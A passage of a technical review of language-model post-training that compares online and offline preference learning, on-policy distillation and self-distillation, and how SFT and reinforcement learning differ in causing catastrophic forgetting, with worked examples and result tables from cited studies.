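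This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns what the networks can represent, not how many examples they need. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. If good summaries follow a simple rule, a reward model may learn it from the available comparisons when a policy trained on them directly would not. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by that rule, a much smaller set than all policies. On this account, fresh samples add no information about people's preferences, but they are a practical way to use the reward model to train a policy that writes good summaries.

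Two findings support the first step of this argument. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Judging summaries therefore seems fairly simple.

If this account is right, the gap should also close when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First they made writing easier by cutting the summaries to two words, and an online round then improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. Next they made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Judging this way requires the reference for each post, and a model that had the reference could simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement in this test, although further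 offline training still raised the score slightly.

The results of both tests have other possible explanations. A two-word summary leaves little room for the model's own text to lead it anywhere unusual. A reward model that cannot predict the references would also label new summaries poorly, so online training would fail even if fresh samples had some other benefit.

The account also doesn't explain part of Tang's experiment. The shuffled dataset contained every label the preference model had given during online training, yet training on it with the IPO loss produced a much worse model on most datasets. An easily learned judge can't explain the difference, because both runs used the same judgements. There are probably two effects. A separate judge generalises better from the human comparisons, and a loss that lowers the probability of bad answers works best on answers the model currently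 writes.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares RLHF and DPO when the theorem's assumption of equally expressive models fails. If the reward model can represent the true preferences but the policy is too limited to represent the best behaviour, RLHF does better. If the policy is flexible enough but the reward model is not, DPO does better. The paper also reports that, with little data, a directly trained reward model was more accurate than the reward implicit in DPO, as Swamy's account would predict.

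### How fresh the answers must be

Later experiments on newer models have mostly confirmed that offline training does worse, but they also show that the answers need not come from the current model. In the mathematics experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, it was enough for the answers to come from a copy of the model that was refreshed every 100 updates. Even their offline condition used answers from the starting model, so these experiments separate the effect of refreshing the answers from the effect of who wrote them.

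They ran the same comparison on requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, with a reward model scoring the answers. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of comparisons a model wins against reference answers, adjusted for length, and Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder prompts. GPT-4o judged both:

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 38.3 | 38.2 |
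| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 55.0 | 54.3 |

On AlpacaEval, training on fixed answers from the starting model produced about 44% of the gain from fully online DPO, and refreshing the answers produced the rest. Refreshing them every ten updates worked nearly as well as refreshing them after every update, though it lost more of the gain on Arena-Hard. Training was too unstable when the answers were refreshed only every 100 updates, an interval that had worked for mathematics. There were only 1,000 prompts, so the model went through the same answers about three times between refreshes.

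Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, designed a method, OAPL, for samples that are older still. Large training systems already use slightly stale samples, because one set of machines writes answers while another updates the model. The usual remedy is to reweight each token by how much likelier it is under the current model than under the one that wrote it, which becomes unreliable as the two move apart. OAPL avoids these weights by setting a target for each answer relative to the model that wrote it. It minimises

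( β · ln( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) − ( r(y) − V ) )²

where π_old is the older model that wrote the answer and r(y) is the reward. V is a kind of average reward for the prompt, β times the logarithm of the mean of exp(r/β) over the group of answers.

In the earlier example of 17 × 6, one answer in four was correct. With β = 1, V is ln((e + 3)/4), about 0.36. The target for the correct answer is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, which makes it about 1.9 times as likely as under π_old. The target for each wrong answer is −0.36, which makes it about 0.7 times as likely. These targets stay the same while the model trains, so the answers remain usable after many updates. Like IPO, the method uses a squared error on a log-ratio, but each answer has its own target, so the model can't minimize the loss by making good and bad answers less likely together.

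On three mathematics competitions, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with OAPL outperformed the same model trained with GRPO. OAPL refreshed its samples every 50 updates, while GRPO's samples were at most one update old. OAPL also remained stable when it refreshed its samples every 100 updates.

For programming, Ritter and colleagues collected answers only twice, about 400 updates apart. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a variant of GRPO. It used about 200,000 samples, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. The comparison somewhat favors OAPL, because the researchers reported the best of four saved versions of their model and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score.

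This narrows Tang's conclusion considerably. The damage from stale samples depends partly on the loss, and a suitable loss can tolerate samples that are hundreds of updates old. But Ritter's method is off-policy only because its samples are old. An earlier version of the same model wrote each one, and a program checked every answer, so the experiments don't show that a model can learn equally well from another model's answers.

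Reusing old data has an additional benefit when training agents that take many steps, because each complete run takes a lot of compute. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a critic to describe in words what is likely to follow from an action, and the policy learns to produce a revised action based on that critique. The critic learns from single recorded steps, so the method doesn't need complete new runs from the current policy. They report better results than earlier methods on reasoning, web browsing and tool use.

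### Whether the model has to write the answers itself

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested more directly whether it matters which model writes the answers, using seven European languages. EuroLLM, a nine-billion-parameter model, wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The researchers then trained with DPO on the best answer and one that scored well below average. They repeated the procedure with answers from Aya, a three-billion-parameter model, and kept everything else the same.

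EuroLLM gained an average of 0.43 points on a set of language tests when trained on its own answers in all seven languages, and 0.20 when trained on Aya's. When the researchers trained on each language separately, the largest gain, 3.6 points in Italian, became a loss of 0.5. DPO on either model's answers avoided most of the forgetting that plain SFT caused.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that it matters who wrote the answers, not how good they are. The evidence for this is weak. The gains were small, and in Danish, Aya's answers worked better than EuroLLM's own when training covered all the languages (1.7 points against 1.1). Aya is also the smaller model, and its answers received lower reward scores, so quality and authorship changed together. A better test would use answers from a stronger model or one of equal quality.

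In Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, the fixed answers sometimes won. They compared answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection, with answers written by the model in training. One preference model labelled both sets, which removes the difference in labels that complicates Tang's comparison. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval after one round of DPO:

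| Model | Before training | Fixed answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama-3, which had already been through extensive post-training, gained three times as much from its own answers as from fixed ones. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT, gained more than twice as much from the fixed ones. In a second round, however, Zephyr's own answers raised its score to 33.3, while fixed answers raised it only to 23.8.

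Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model that has not yet learned what people prefer needs varied examples, because its own answers may not show the preferred behaviour. Once it can produce such answers, choosing among them becomes more useful. This fits Zhao and colleagues' point that online preference training is still limited by what the learner writes. The first stage also resembles the case in which all four attempts at 17 × 6 are wrong and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Phi-2 is a less convincing example, because neither kind of data changed its score much.

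Fresh answers are also harder to judge accurately. In Tang's experiments, the preference model became less accurate during online training because the new answers grew less like those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues may have had the same problem with online DPO in Danish. Offline DPO raised the score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO changed it by no more than 0.2. They suggest that the model was exploiting the reward model's biases, but they tested only one language and sampled 16 answers per prompt instead of 64. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which uses a small model to label answers for a larger one, warns that its method may work poorly online unless the labeller is updated as the larger model changes.

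The judge's limits matter less when an independent source can label each new answer. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applied DPO to a model that predicts protein structures, using an external scorer that allowed a limited number of evaluations. Scores measured similarity to the target structure on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 evaluations, online and offline DPO did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average of 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many evaluations it had. Swamy's puzzle doesn't arise here because each evaluation of a new structure adds information the original data lacked.

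## Distillation on the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes answers and the teacher model scores every token, whereas ordinary distillation trains the student to imitate answers the teacher wrote.

This is the closest language-model counterpart of DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that a learner gets into. A human driver has to supply each label by hand, but a teacher model can score a whole answer in one pass through its network. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, write both kinds of distillation as a single loss. For a prompt x and an answer y of L tokens, it is the average over answers drawn from ρ of

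(1/L) · Σ D( student(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁), teacher(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ), summed from n = 1 to L

Here D measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's, and ρ is the model that writes the answers. Training is off-policy if ρ is the teacher and on-policy if ρ is the student. Nothing else has to change, and the teacher gives feedback on every token either way, so distillation is a better test of which model should write the prefixes than a comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning.

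### One update, token by token

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a study from an AI company, describes a simple version:

1. The student writes an answer, and the program records the probability of each token it picked.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the answer and computes the probability it would have given each of those tokens. It writes nothing itself.
3. The program computes a penalty for each token, ln(student's probability / teacher's probability).
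4. It uses the negative of this penalty as the token's advantage and updates the student as in reinforcement learning.
5. The slightly changed student writes new answers.

Suppose the student answers "What is 17 × 6?" with "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 48, so 108". The penalties might be:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.04 |
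| 48 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.40 |
| 108 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The update makes "48" much less likely and hardly changes the other two. GRPO would have given every token in this answer, including the correct "60", the same advantage.

The penalty's average over the tokens the student might have written is the reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher). If "42" were the only alternative to "48", its penalty would be ln(0.40/0.98), or −0.90, and the average would be 0.6 · 3.40 − 0.4 · 0.90 = 1.68 nats. Training lowers this average by bringing the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Other versions compare the two models' full distributions at each position, which gives more information than the sampled token alone.

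The wrong result, "108", gets almost no penalty because it follows from "48". Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer.

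Each token's score depends only on the teacher's prediction at that point, and the update ignores how the token affects later tokens. So the student learns to backtrack after "48" only if the teacher would.

### The first comparisons

In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) took the idea directly from imitation learning. They also tried training on the student's text alone, whereas an earlier method had mixed it with a fixed dataset. Their teacher was a T5 model with about three billion parameters, and their students ranged from 77 million to 800 million. All the models had already been through SFT on the task, because a student has to produce reasonably good text before a teacher's feedback is useful.

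The tasks were summarising news articles, translating English into German and solving school mathematics problems. On-policy students gained 1.7 to 2.1 times as much over their starting scores as students trained with standard distillation. On summarising, the smallest student did better when trained on-policy with 5% of the articles and no human summaries than when trained with standard distillation on all the articles and their summaries. On the mathematics problems, scores generally rose with the share of student-written text once that share passed 25%. Generating the student's text about doubled the computation needed for training.

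In mathematics, at least, these experiments varied more than who wrote the prefixes. The fixed dataset had about 5,300 solutions written by a much larger model. Training took 40,000 updates with 32 solutions each, enough to go through a dataset of that size about 240 times. The on-policy student kept writing new solutions, so some of its advantage may have come from more varied training data.

### Scores and compute in larger models

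The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba used the method for the smaller models in its Qwen3 family. Each student first trained on text written by larger Qwen3 models, then wrote its own answers and learned to match a larger model's probabilities on them. For the eight-billion-parameter student, the developers compared this second stage with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems:

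| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

In the report, distillation led to higher scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute, though it needs a stronger model as the teacher. Distillation also raised the share of AIME problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not. The gain was only one problem out of 30 in each year's competition, so it is weak evidence that distillation taught the student anything new.

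Both methods train on the student's own text, so the comparison supports using detailed feedback from a stronger model but doesn't show whether the student or the teacher should write the prefixes. To test that, the developers would have had to train on more of the teacher's text for the same 1,800 hours.

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on answers to 400,000 prompts, and the model reached 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, then raised its score to 70%. The lab extrapolated from the fine-tuning trend and estimated that fine-tuning alone would need about two million prompts to reach the same score. On-policy distillation would then take about a ninth of the compute, or a thirtieth if the fine-tuning total includes the compute the teacher uses to write the answers.

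Nobody ran the larger SFT experiment, and the trend might not have continued. The two stages also used different teachers. QwQ-32B wrote the fine-tuning answers, and the finished Qwen3-8B scored the student's text.

A second experiment shows how much it matters that the teacher scores every token. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 updates. It came close even when it practised on a single calculus problem, writing 5,120 answers to it over 20 updates. Reinforcement learning gave only one score per answer, so the first model had to find a good way of reasoning by trial and error. The teacher had already learned that way of reasoning and scored each token by it, so the copy could keep learning from repeated attempts at one problem.

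### A teacher that has seen the solution

On-policy distillation usually needs a stronger model as the teacher, which the developers of the strongest models don't have. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only the problem. The teacher is a frozen copy of the initial student, and its prompt adds a reference solution. The prompt also tells the teacher to understand that solution and then solve the problem in its own way. The student writes an answer, both copies compute next-token probabilities at every position in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

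The approach assumes that explaining a known solution is easier than finding one. Zhao's team tested it on Qwen3 models that had already been through post-training, using up to 30,000 problems. The scores are average percentages on four sets of competition mathematics:

| Model size | Before | SFT on the solutions | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
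| 4 billion | 48.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.8 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 30.4 |

The gains were small, but Zhao and colleagues report that self-distillation generated four to eight times fewer tokens overall than GRPO. It used one answer per problem, cut off at about 2,000 tokens, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each.

The comparison with SFT is more useful because both methods had the same solutions, which a stronger model had written in its own style. SFT trained the student to imitate them, while self-distillation used them only as a hint for the teacher. In self-distillation, the student wrote the prefixes instead of the stronger model, and the targets came from a copy of the student. Either change could explain the difference in results.

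The hint is also hidden knowledge, which can lead to the shortcuts that Robert and Qader described. Other researchers have used self-distillation, with a demonstration as the hint, to teach a model new tasks without making it lose old skills.

### Problems the model writes for itself

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) removes both the reference solutions and the problems. People supply only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra", and the model writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer for each. Two filters then determine which questions are kept.

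The first filter checks that the question is well posed. The model has to reach the same answer again without seeing its earlier work, and once more after rewording the question. The second filter has the student answer each question several times and drops the question as too easy if every answer matches the original. The model can answer the remaining questions consistently under careful conditions, but the student still sometimes gets them wrong. Because the second filter uses the current student, the questions should get harder as the student improves.

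Training then works as in self-distillation, with the model's own reasoning and answer as the hint. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's over many updates, so one bad batch doesn't change the targets much. After each round, the model writes a new set of questions.

A small Google model, Gemma 4 E2B, improved by 10.2 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It also improved on tests of school mathematics, graduate-level science and common sense. A version for images, which started from unlabelled pictures, gained 6.9 points on a test of questions about photographs. These are the scores of the averaged teacher, which was more accurate than the student, so averaging probably accounts for some of the gain.

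Training on its own unchecked answers can help a model that has the relevant knowledge but uses it unreliably. Sick and colleagues interpret their results in this way, as drawing out abilities the model already had. But the method can leave false beliefs in place. In the stock-trading example, a model that wrote "buy, profit" and trained on that text stayed certain of a profit. The filters don't solve this problem, since they test answers for consistency, not truth. A false belief that the model holds firmly would pass the first filter every time.

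### When the teacher's scores mislead

The developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 had all adopted on-policy distillation by early 2026, but it was unclear which of a teacher's scores were useful. A teacher might give "four" a low score just because it would have written "4". *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a teacher's scores point towards a correct answer.

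They had a student write 200 answers to a question and then many thousands of continuations from points where those answers diverged. They used the continuations to estimate how often each possible next token led to a correct answer, and from these estimates computed the ideal update at each point, the one that would most increase the student's chance of answering correctly. They compared it with the update from distillation using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

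For two Qwen3 students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the similarity on a reading test averaged about 0.03, with a standard deviation across tokens of more than 0.8. The teacher's scores were therefore often harmful at individual tokens and only slightly helpful overall. A slight average benefit can still add up over millions of tokens. The researchers did not train any models to test how well the similarity predicts results.

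The scores were more useful when the student's answer was incorrect. For the larger student on the reading test, the average similarity was 0.058 along incorrect answers and 0.001 along correct ones. This fits the original argument for asking an expert about a learner's mistakes. It also suggests that much of the feedback on correct answers concerns style.

No single teacher was best in every case. The smaller student got more useful scores from a self-teacher (a copy of itself) that had seen a correct solution than from larger models. For the larger student, an eight-billion-parameter teacher did about as well as the best self-teacher on the reading test. Adding a wrong solution to the hint made the scores less useful on ordinary questions, but that hint worked best on the two hardest of four competition problems. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that a student can only use guidance it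 can follow.

The teacher may not need to know the answers. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a teacher with additional post-training can be more useful than a stronger one trained by the same recipe as the student. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a teacher with additional post-training still helped when it failed every training problem, while one trained by the student's recipe didn't help even when it solved them all. The paper suggests that the student learns the pattern of the teacher's uncertainty, meaning where its predictions are confident and where they are spread out. The researchers tested this by constructing artificial teachers with altered patterns. If they are right, such a teacher differs from DAgger's expert, whose labels are useful because they are correct.

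### Text the teacher would never write

A student's text can also be so unlike the teacher's that the teacher's scores become unreliable. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes students that finish a solution and then keep writing. When the text is already repetitive, the teacher may predict more repetition because that is the most likely continuation, so its scores don't discourage the student from continuing.

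They distilled an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a four-billion-parameter base model. The scores are average percentages on three mathematics tests:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.7 |
| Fixed teacher answers | 33.1 |
| On-policy distillation | 25.8 |
| On-policy distillation, with repair | 38.9 |
| The same, with seven answers per problem | 39.1 |
| Branching, with repair | 44.4 |

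Without the repair, on-policy distillation did worse than training on fixed answers. This student was a base model, whereas the students in the T5 and Qwen3 experiments had already learned to write reasonable answers through SFT. Software agents trained entirely on their own runs had a similar problem when early runs made no progress.

The repair is an extra loss that doesn't depend on the teacher. A program looks for specific faults, such as text after the final answer, and marks which tokens should or should not come next. If the student assigns a probability of 0.2 to stopping at the right place, the loss adds −ln 0.2, or 1.61, times a fixed weight. The repair raised the score by 13 points, but training on fixed answers did not include this loss, so 38.9 against 33.1 is not an even comparison.

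Branching addresses a different weakness. A single answer shows only one way of continuing from each point. The program picks up to three points where the student is uncertain or disagrees with the teacher, and the student writes two new continuations from each, which the teacher also scores. This gives up to seven answers per problem, including the original, and worked better than seven answers written independently.

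In *What Shared Prefixes Hide* (2026), the student writes its answer normally, but when the program replays the answer for training, it masks parts of the text so the student can't see them.

### Changing only the author of the prefixes

Most of these experiments changed the teacher, the targets or the amount of text as well as who wrote it. Piskorz and colleagues separated these factors. They distilled eight-billion-parameter Llama models into one-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. Either the student or the teacher wrote the text, and in both cases the student learned from the teacher's full next-token distribution. They also varied the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

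The best settings reached 72% accuracy with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. The direction of the divergence mattered much more than who wrote the text. With forward KL, KL(teacher‖student), accuracy was between 71% and 73% for both sources of text. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%.

The update formulas explain this difference. Suppose the teacher gives "42" a probability of 0.98 and the student gives it 0.01, with "48" the only alternative. Forward KL pushes up the student's raw score for "42" in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities, 0.97. Reverse KL multiplies its push by the student's probability, so the push is only about 0.08. It is therefore slow to teach tokens that the student almost never writes. It mainly suppresses tokens that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher, and these appear most often in the student's own text.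 Accordingly, in tests with mixtures of the two models' text, reverse KL did better when the text was closer to the student's, at least with small updates.

So with the same teacher and equally dense feedback, training on the student's own prefixes made it no more accurate than training on fixed data, at least on the kind of problem it had trained on. The fixed data were also better than in the T5 experiments, because the teacher had written them and supplied its probabilities for every token. That may be why the advantage Agarwal found did not reappear.

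The prefixes did matter on harder problems. Students that had learned to combine three numbers to reach a target were tested on four, and those trained on their own text scored 10 to 15% higher, with either direction of KL. The advantage did not reliably last. After 300 reinforcement learning updates on four-number problems, the best students were ones trained on the teacher's text, even though they had started near zero.

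Who wrote the training text also affected which of the teacher's habits the student picked up. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, nearly all the students switched to Spanish, but those trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept to English. This is probably because English is still a plausible continuation of an English prefix, even for this teacher.

The answers in these experiments averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had little chance to compound. On mathematics problems where the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens, training on the student's own text with reverse KL gave the best result of any setting. If errors compound, training on the student's own text should have an advantage on longer answers, but the researchers ran each setting only once.

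## Learning a new task without losing old skills

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In the distillation experiments of Piskorz and colleagues, students learned the task they practised about equally well whether they trained on their own text or the teacher's. Two methods that teach a task equally well may still differ in how much they worsen the model's performance on other tasks.

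In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how well SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) preserve old skills. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. For RL, they used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. For SFT, larger models wrote the mathematics and chemistry solutions. The researchers then tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

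Forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, so the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills. With RL, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. With SFT, those scores fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. On chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their old abilities until they approached high accuracy on the new task. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, had the same trade-off under SFT.

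### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. This required hundreds of training runs, so they built a toy task. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothes and to label handwritten digits by parity. Any even label was correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so the parity task had many equally good solutions, as do most questions put to a language model. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothes.

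The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task and 71% in the language models. Changes in the network's weights or activations explained only 34% to 58%. The KL divergence is convenient because measuring it requires no data from old tasks, but Shenfeld and colleagues could not explain why a shift on the new task harms performance on old ones.

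Suppose a similar task has three acceptable labels for a picture. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and the wrong labels share the remaining 0.2. One way to make the model always right is to remove the wrong labels and divide the other probabilities by 0.8, which keeps the correct labels in their existing proportions. Another is to train the model on a dataset that always uses the second label.

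| Model | First label | Second label | Third label | Wrong labels | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Own correct answers, reweighted | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Fixed labels | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

Both trained models are always right, but the second diverges about ten times as much from the starting model. The first model's divergence is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22, because each correct label has become 1.25 times as likely. The second model's is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. RL tends towards solutions like the first because it reinforces answers the model already gives, whereas SFT trains the model on whatever labels the dataset contains.

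The table reports KL(new‖old), the order used in the theorem about RL. The forgetting law uses KL(old‖new), which would be infinite for both solutions because each rules out labels that the starting model sometimes chose. But real networks never reach a probability of exactly zero. If training leaves 1% of the probability on the labels it discourages, spread in their original proportions, KL(old‖new) is about 0.43 nats for the reweighted answers and 3.82 for the fixed labels. The reweighted answers have the lower divergence in either order. In the toy task, KL(new‖old) predicted forgetting almost as well as KL(old‖new), with an R² of 0.93.

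### Fixed datasets that match or beat RL

If forgetting depends on distance and not on the training method, SFT should cause little forgetting when its dataset keeps the model close to where it started. The toy task is simple enough that Shenfeld and colleagues could construct the ideal dataset. For each picture, they sampled from the correct labels in proportion to the starting model's probabilities, as in the reweighted row above. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL and gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old skills of any method they tried.

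A network trained by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched its teacher's accuracy on both the new task and the old one.

These two results considerably limit the case for on-policy training. A model can learn from fixed data without forgetting more than it would under RL, if fitting the data requires a small enough change to the model. On-policy sampling is a useful way to find such data, because nobody can list every correct answer to an open-ended question with the model's probability for each, and someone must train a model with RL before another model can imitate it.

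In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues tried something similar with language models. They saved the answers a model wrote during a GRPO run and used them for SFT. The resulting models improved slightly less on the new task than models trained with GRPO, and forgot slightly more of their old skills.

SFT on a fixed dataset also seems to cause less forgetting when the model that wrote the data resembles the learner. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on demonstrations written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma 3 model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. The paper attributes this difference to how compatible the teacher and student were. The two students also differed in their earlier training, since only the Gemma model had been post-trained.

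### Whether training against wrong answers matters

In the four-way comparison on chemistry questions, the source of the answers mattered, while training against wrong answers, which could also have explained RL's advantage, made little difference. GRPO and the variant that ignores wrong answers had similar trade-offs, but SimPO, which trains against another model's wrong answers, behaved like SFT. GRPO and its variant, which both sample from the model being trained, also reached the same accuracy as the other two methods with a smaller KL divergence.

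Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found the same gap but explained it differently. They trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven tasks in turn. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its best level on each task by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. Removing the KL penalty made training unstable but hardly changed the final accuracy.

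Shenfeld and colleagues describe Lai's explanation as learning from negative examples, but the explanation in the 2026 revision of Lai's paper is selective updates. GRPO skips prompts whose sampled answers all score the same, while SFT keeps training the model towards the given answer even if the model has already learned it or has no chance of producing it.

Two of Chen's results count against this explanation. REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm, has no advantage calculation, so it still updates the model when every answer is right. Models trained with it learned less than those trained with GRPO but usually forgot about as little. After training on general-knowledge questions, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model lost 38.5 points on other tasks with SFT and none with either RL algorithm.

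The other half of Lai's explanation could still hold, because REINFORCE skips prompts that the model always gets wrong, since their reward is zero. But SFT on the starting model's own correct answers also skips those prompts, and it caused a lot of forgetting.

### How fresh the samples must be

Chen's figures for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters show how little it helped to have the starting model write the dataset. Each cell gives the average number of points lost on other tasks, with KL(old‖new) in brackets:

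| Source of the answers | Trained on instruction following | Trained on general knowledge | Trained on arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much larger model | 6.2 (47.8) | 11.9 (9.2) | 29.5 (846.6) |
| The starting model, correct answers only | 3.0 (25.0) | 14.0 (3.0) | 19.5 (896.1) |
| The current model, under GRPO | 0.6 (1.5) | 0.5 (0.4) | 0.9 (34.9) |

Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts was nearly enough to prevent forgetting. Two Qwen models trained this way roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on instruction following and general knowledge, with little or no forgetting. Lanchantin and colleagues likewise found that slightly stale samples did no harm in preference training.

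The middle row is hard to reconcile with the toy task, because correct answers sampled from the starting model follow exactly the reweighted distribution that made SFT forget least in that task. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues drew only five answers per prompt, a tiny fraction of what a language model might write, so two passes of SFT may teach the model those particular texts instead of the distribution behind them. This is less likely in the toy task, which has only ten possible labels.

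The KL figures don't fit the forgetting law neatly either. GRPO has the lowest divergence and the least forgetting in every column, but on general knowledge and arithmetic, the SFT model with the larger divergence forgot less than the other SFT model. Across all their models and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting. A straight-line fit would therefore have an R² of about 0.27, far below the 0.71 that Shenfeld and colleagues got with a curve.

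### Learning from demonstrations without a reward

RL needs a way to score answers, but often a developer has only examples of good ones. For this case, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to match a teacher, which is the same model with a demonstration in its prompt. The teacher has to be good at the task and still close to the student. On tool use, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of problems unaided and all of them when given the right demonstration. With the demonstration, it was 0.68 nats from the starting model, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

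The researchers then trained one model on tool use, chemistry and medical questions, one after another. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with SFT each skill declined once training moved to the next task.

Another experiment tested whether a good teacher is enough without on-policy training. The teacher wrote a fixed dataset, and the model trained on it either by SFT or by matching the teacher's probabilities. Both methods worked better on tool use than SFT on the original demonstrations, but worse than on-policy training. The experiment measured only performance on the new task, so it doesn't show whether training on the fixed dataset causes more forgetting than on-policy training.

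Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. Its results depend on how well the model can use a demonstration. On chemistry questions, it did worse than SFT with a three-billion-parameter model, four points better with seven billion and seven points better with 14 billion. Student models sometimes opened their answers with phrases like "Based on the text", although only the teacher had been given any text.

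### How much of the gap comes from the settings

The strongest objection to this work is that researchers may have trained their SFT models too aggressively. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran experiments from the self-distillation paper and from Chen's. On tool use, lowering the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update) reduced SFT's score on the new task by about one point but kept its score on the old ones more than nine points higher. When they reran the experiment in which Chen's Llama model had lost 38.5 points, using different settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

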